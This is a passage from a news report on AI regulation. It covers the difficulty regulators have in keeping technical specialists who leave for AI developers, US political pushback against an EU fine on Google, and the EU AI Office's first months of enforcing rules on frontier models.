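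Keeping those specialists may be harder, because AI developers recruit from the same small group and can offer equity. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report on SB 53, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

Even a well-staffed regulator needs political support. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened tariffs. Chloé Touzet of the safety group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Four months into enforcement, the AI Office had asked many questions but had not announced a fine or ordered a frontier model off the market.
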